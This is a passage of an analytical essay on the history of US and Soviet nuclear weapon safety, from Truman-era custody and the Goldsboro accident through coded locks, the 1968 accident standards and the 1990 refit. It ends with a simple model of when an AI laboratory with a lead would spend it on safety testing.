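Unlike the experiment, the history of nuclear weapons involves real national goals. While the United States was the only nuclear power, it kept its bombs under tight control. President Truman gave the armed forces no complete weapons until 1951, and then only nine, which went to Guam, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Crews stored the nuclear core of an early bomb separately, so a fire or crash couldn't set off a nuclear explosion while the core was out of the bomb.

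This may not be a case of a leader using its advantage to be careful, because there were other reasons for it. Truman wanted civilians to control the bomb, and the early designs had separate cores. The President and the Bomb notes elsewhere that engineers gave those weapons no special safety devices because they assumed an accident would break a bomb before it could explode.

Much of this caution disappeared in the late 1950s. The United States was still ahead, but it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, and it feared a surprise attack. It adopted "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material already inside. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* explains that these were ready at once but easier to set off by accident or without permission. Bombers carried them in the air around the clock. In *The Origins and Evolution of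 S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001), who spent three decades on weapon safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts, recalls that staff treated delivery dates as "absolute requirements".

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published the accident reports, a single switch, still set to "safe", prevented it from exploding.

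#### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By September 1961 the US government knew it was ahead in nuclear weapons. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in a television interview that the American stockpile was "several times that of the Soviet Union" (quoted in Leitenberg, 1995, *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*). Nine months later President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe.

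The timing fits the theory that a secure leader becomes careful, but the reasons in the documents are different. The order and its attached memo, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), list four things locks might do: stop a mentally ill person from firing a weapon, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless. None of these is about crashes or fires. According to Bellovin (2004), the original motive was to keep the weapons from America's own allies. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to those allies until there were plans for locks.

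The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a State Department lawyer summed up their position as "all is well with the atomic stockpile program". The State Department was more worried, and warned that one accidental explosion could end the programme of stationing weapons abroad, or start a war if a local commander mistook it for an attack. Italian negotiators had repeatedly asked about safety.

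In the memo, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, answered the Joint Chiefs' objection. In an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding a weapon, who would then be as ready to use it as before. The locks would cost about $23 million.

Caution therefore required little sacrifice, yet the order covered only the NATO weapons. Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers, resisted locks on its own bombs for almost twenty more years. America's lead over its rival was the same in both cases. The difference was that the government distrusted its allies' control of the weapons more than its own air force's.

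### How accidents led to safer designs

Protection against accidents came after more accidents had happened. In 1966 a bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland. In both cases conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Sandia National Laboratories lists four accidents that led to change: these two, Goldsboro, and a 1964 accident in Indiana.

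After Thule the United States stopped flying armed bombers on constant alert. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set new standards for accidental explosions, reproduced in Ullrich's *Turning Point* (2017). A weapon could have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding by itself over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than a one-in-a-million chance in an accident. Designers had previously worked to one in a million without specifying the period. If each of 10,000 weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding over its lifetime, the chance of at least one explosion is about 1 per cent. At one in a billion, it is 0.001 per cent.

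The new standards came while the Soviet Union was quickly catching up in long-range missiles, so a growing lead can't explain them. But the United States could give up the bomber flights with little loss of security, because it now had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack. It needed to be confident that it could strike back, which didn't require being ahead.

Sandia's engineers developed two kinds of component to meet the standards. A strong link blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives a distinctive signal that a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A weak link fails early in a fire, so the bomb stops working before the strong link can give way. The first weapon with both entered service in 1977, according to Sandia National Laboratories.

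#### Sixteen years of delay

Thousands of older weapons had no such protection. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government that it needed to retire or refit seven types of weapon carried by aircraft. Stevens's history, as the National Security Archive summarises it, describes the response as "mostly delaying actions". Some officials were furious when engineers showed them weapon parts burned and crushed in tests.

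Nationalism explains little of this resistance, since the engineers wanted a strong national arsenal too. Some of Sandia's own managers opposed the refit because it would imply that their earlier designs were faulty and would take money from new ones. The armed forces also had a fair argument, because a new safety mechanism in the 1960s had worked so badly that the Navy lost almost all confidence in one type of submarine warhead and had to replace every warhead of that type.

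The lack of a disaster also made the danger easier to dismiss. By the late 1960s, 23 American weapons had been in fires without detonating. This was weak evidence of safety, because even if every fire had a 5 per cent chance of setting off a weapon, there would be a 31 per cent chance that none of the 23 would detonate. Secrecy made the risk harder to judge, because the military didn't tell weapon designers about many of the accidents.

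The delay ended in 1990, after Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and *The Washington Post* reported the problem. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney then permanently banned crews from loading the last of the suspect weapons, a short-range missile, onto alert bombers in peacetime. That December, an expert panel reported in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade, and that Cold War programmes had put military requirements, such as lighter and more powerful warheads, ahead of safety.

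The panel also thought the end of the Cold War made it possible to demand higher standards, so less rivalry probably helped. Acting had also become easier because few of the old weapons were left. These changes coincided with the hearings and news reports, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Unlike the end of the Cold War, though, public attention explains why Cheney singled out this missile.

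### The Soviet Union as the follower

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear weapons in the 1950s and early 1960s but was in some ways more careful with them, which is evidence against the idea that falling behind makes an actor reckless. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that it kept most of its warheads in storage and kept its early missiles on duty without warheads attached. He found no sign that its bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board.

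Part of the reason was technical. The first Soviet weapons needed specialists to assemble them, and the early missiles couldn't stay ready for long. From the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union had missiles that could be kept ready in silos, it installed the warheads and gave the crews custody of them. The leadership also wanted to decide for itself when to release a weapon, which was a selfish reason for a precaution that also protected everyone else.

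The Soviets introduced locks much later than the Americans did. But the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by 1991 all Soviet long-range weapons had them, and that Soviet missiles, unlike American ones, also carried explosive charges that could destroy a missile launched by mistake. Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, so the comparison may make the Soviets look more careful than they were. Still, it doesn't support a simple rule that the follower is less careful.

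### When a leader would spend its margin on safety

An actor has to know that it is ahead before it can use its lead for safety. Consider a laboratory that values winning safely at 100 and a disaster at 0. If it releases its AI now, it will win the race but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so releasing now is worth 80. Three months of tests would halve that danger. If its lead is certain, testing is worth 90 and it should test. The decision is harder if there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will overtake it during those three months:

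| Value of a rival's win to the laboratory | Release now | Test, with a certain lead | Test, with an uncertain lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 87 |

If the laboratory's lead is certain, it tests regardless of how it views its rival, but if the lead is uncertain, it tests only if it wouldn't much mind the rival winning. Hostility towards a rival therefore matters most when the race might be close, or when the leader thinks it might be, as the United States did in the late 1950s.

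Even when the lead is secure, another part of the motive matters, which is whose losses the leader counts. In the example, testing gains the laboratory 10 points. If testing lost it 12 points in sales, it would skip the tests even with no rival. If it also counted an equal gain to outsiders, testing would be worth 20 points and it would go ahead. This is the most plausible version of Turchin's prediction, in which the winner would neglect only the accidents that harmed other people.

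A leader also has to believe that the danger is real. A laboratory that thought testing would lower the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 would see a gain of only 1 percentage point. The American government took the risk of accidental nuclear explosions more seriously after the accidents at Palomares and Thule, neither of which caused one. Waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn about a technology when the first serious one might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

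Outside scrutiny can reveal the danger earlier, but it only helps if the outsiders have some power over the leader. Sandia's engineers had the evidence by 1974 but couldn't make the armed forces act on it. Congress could, because it controlled the budget. Italy could press for safer weapons because the United States wanted to keep them in Italy. People in a country with nothing the leader needed would have to depend on the leader caring about them.
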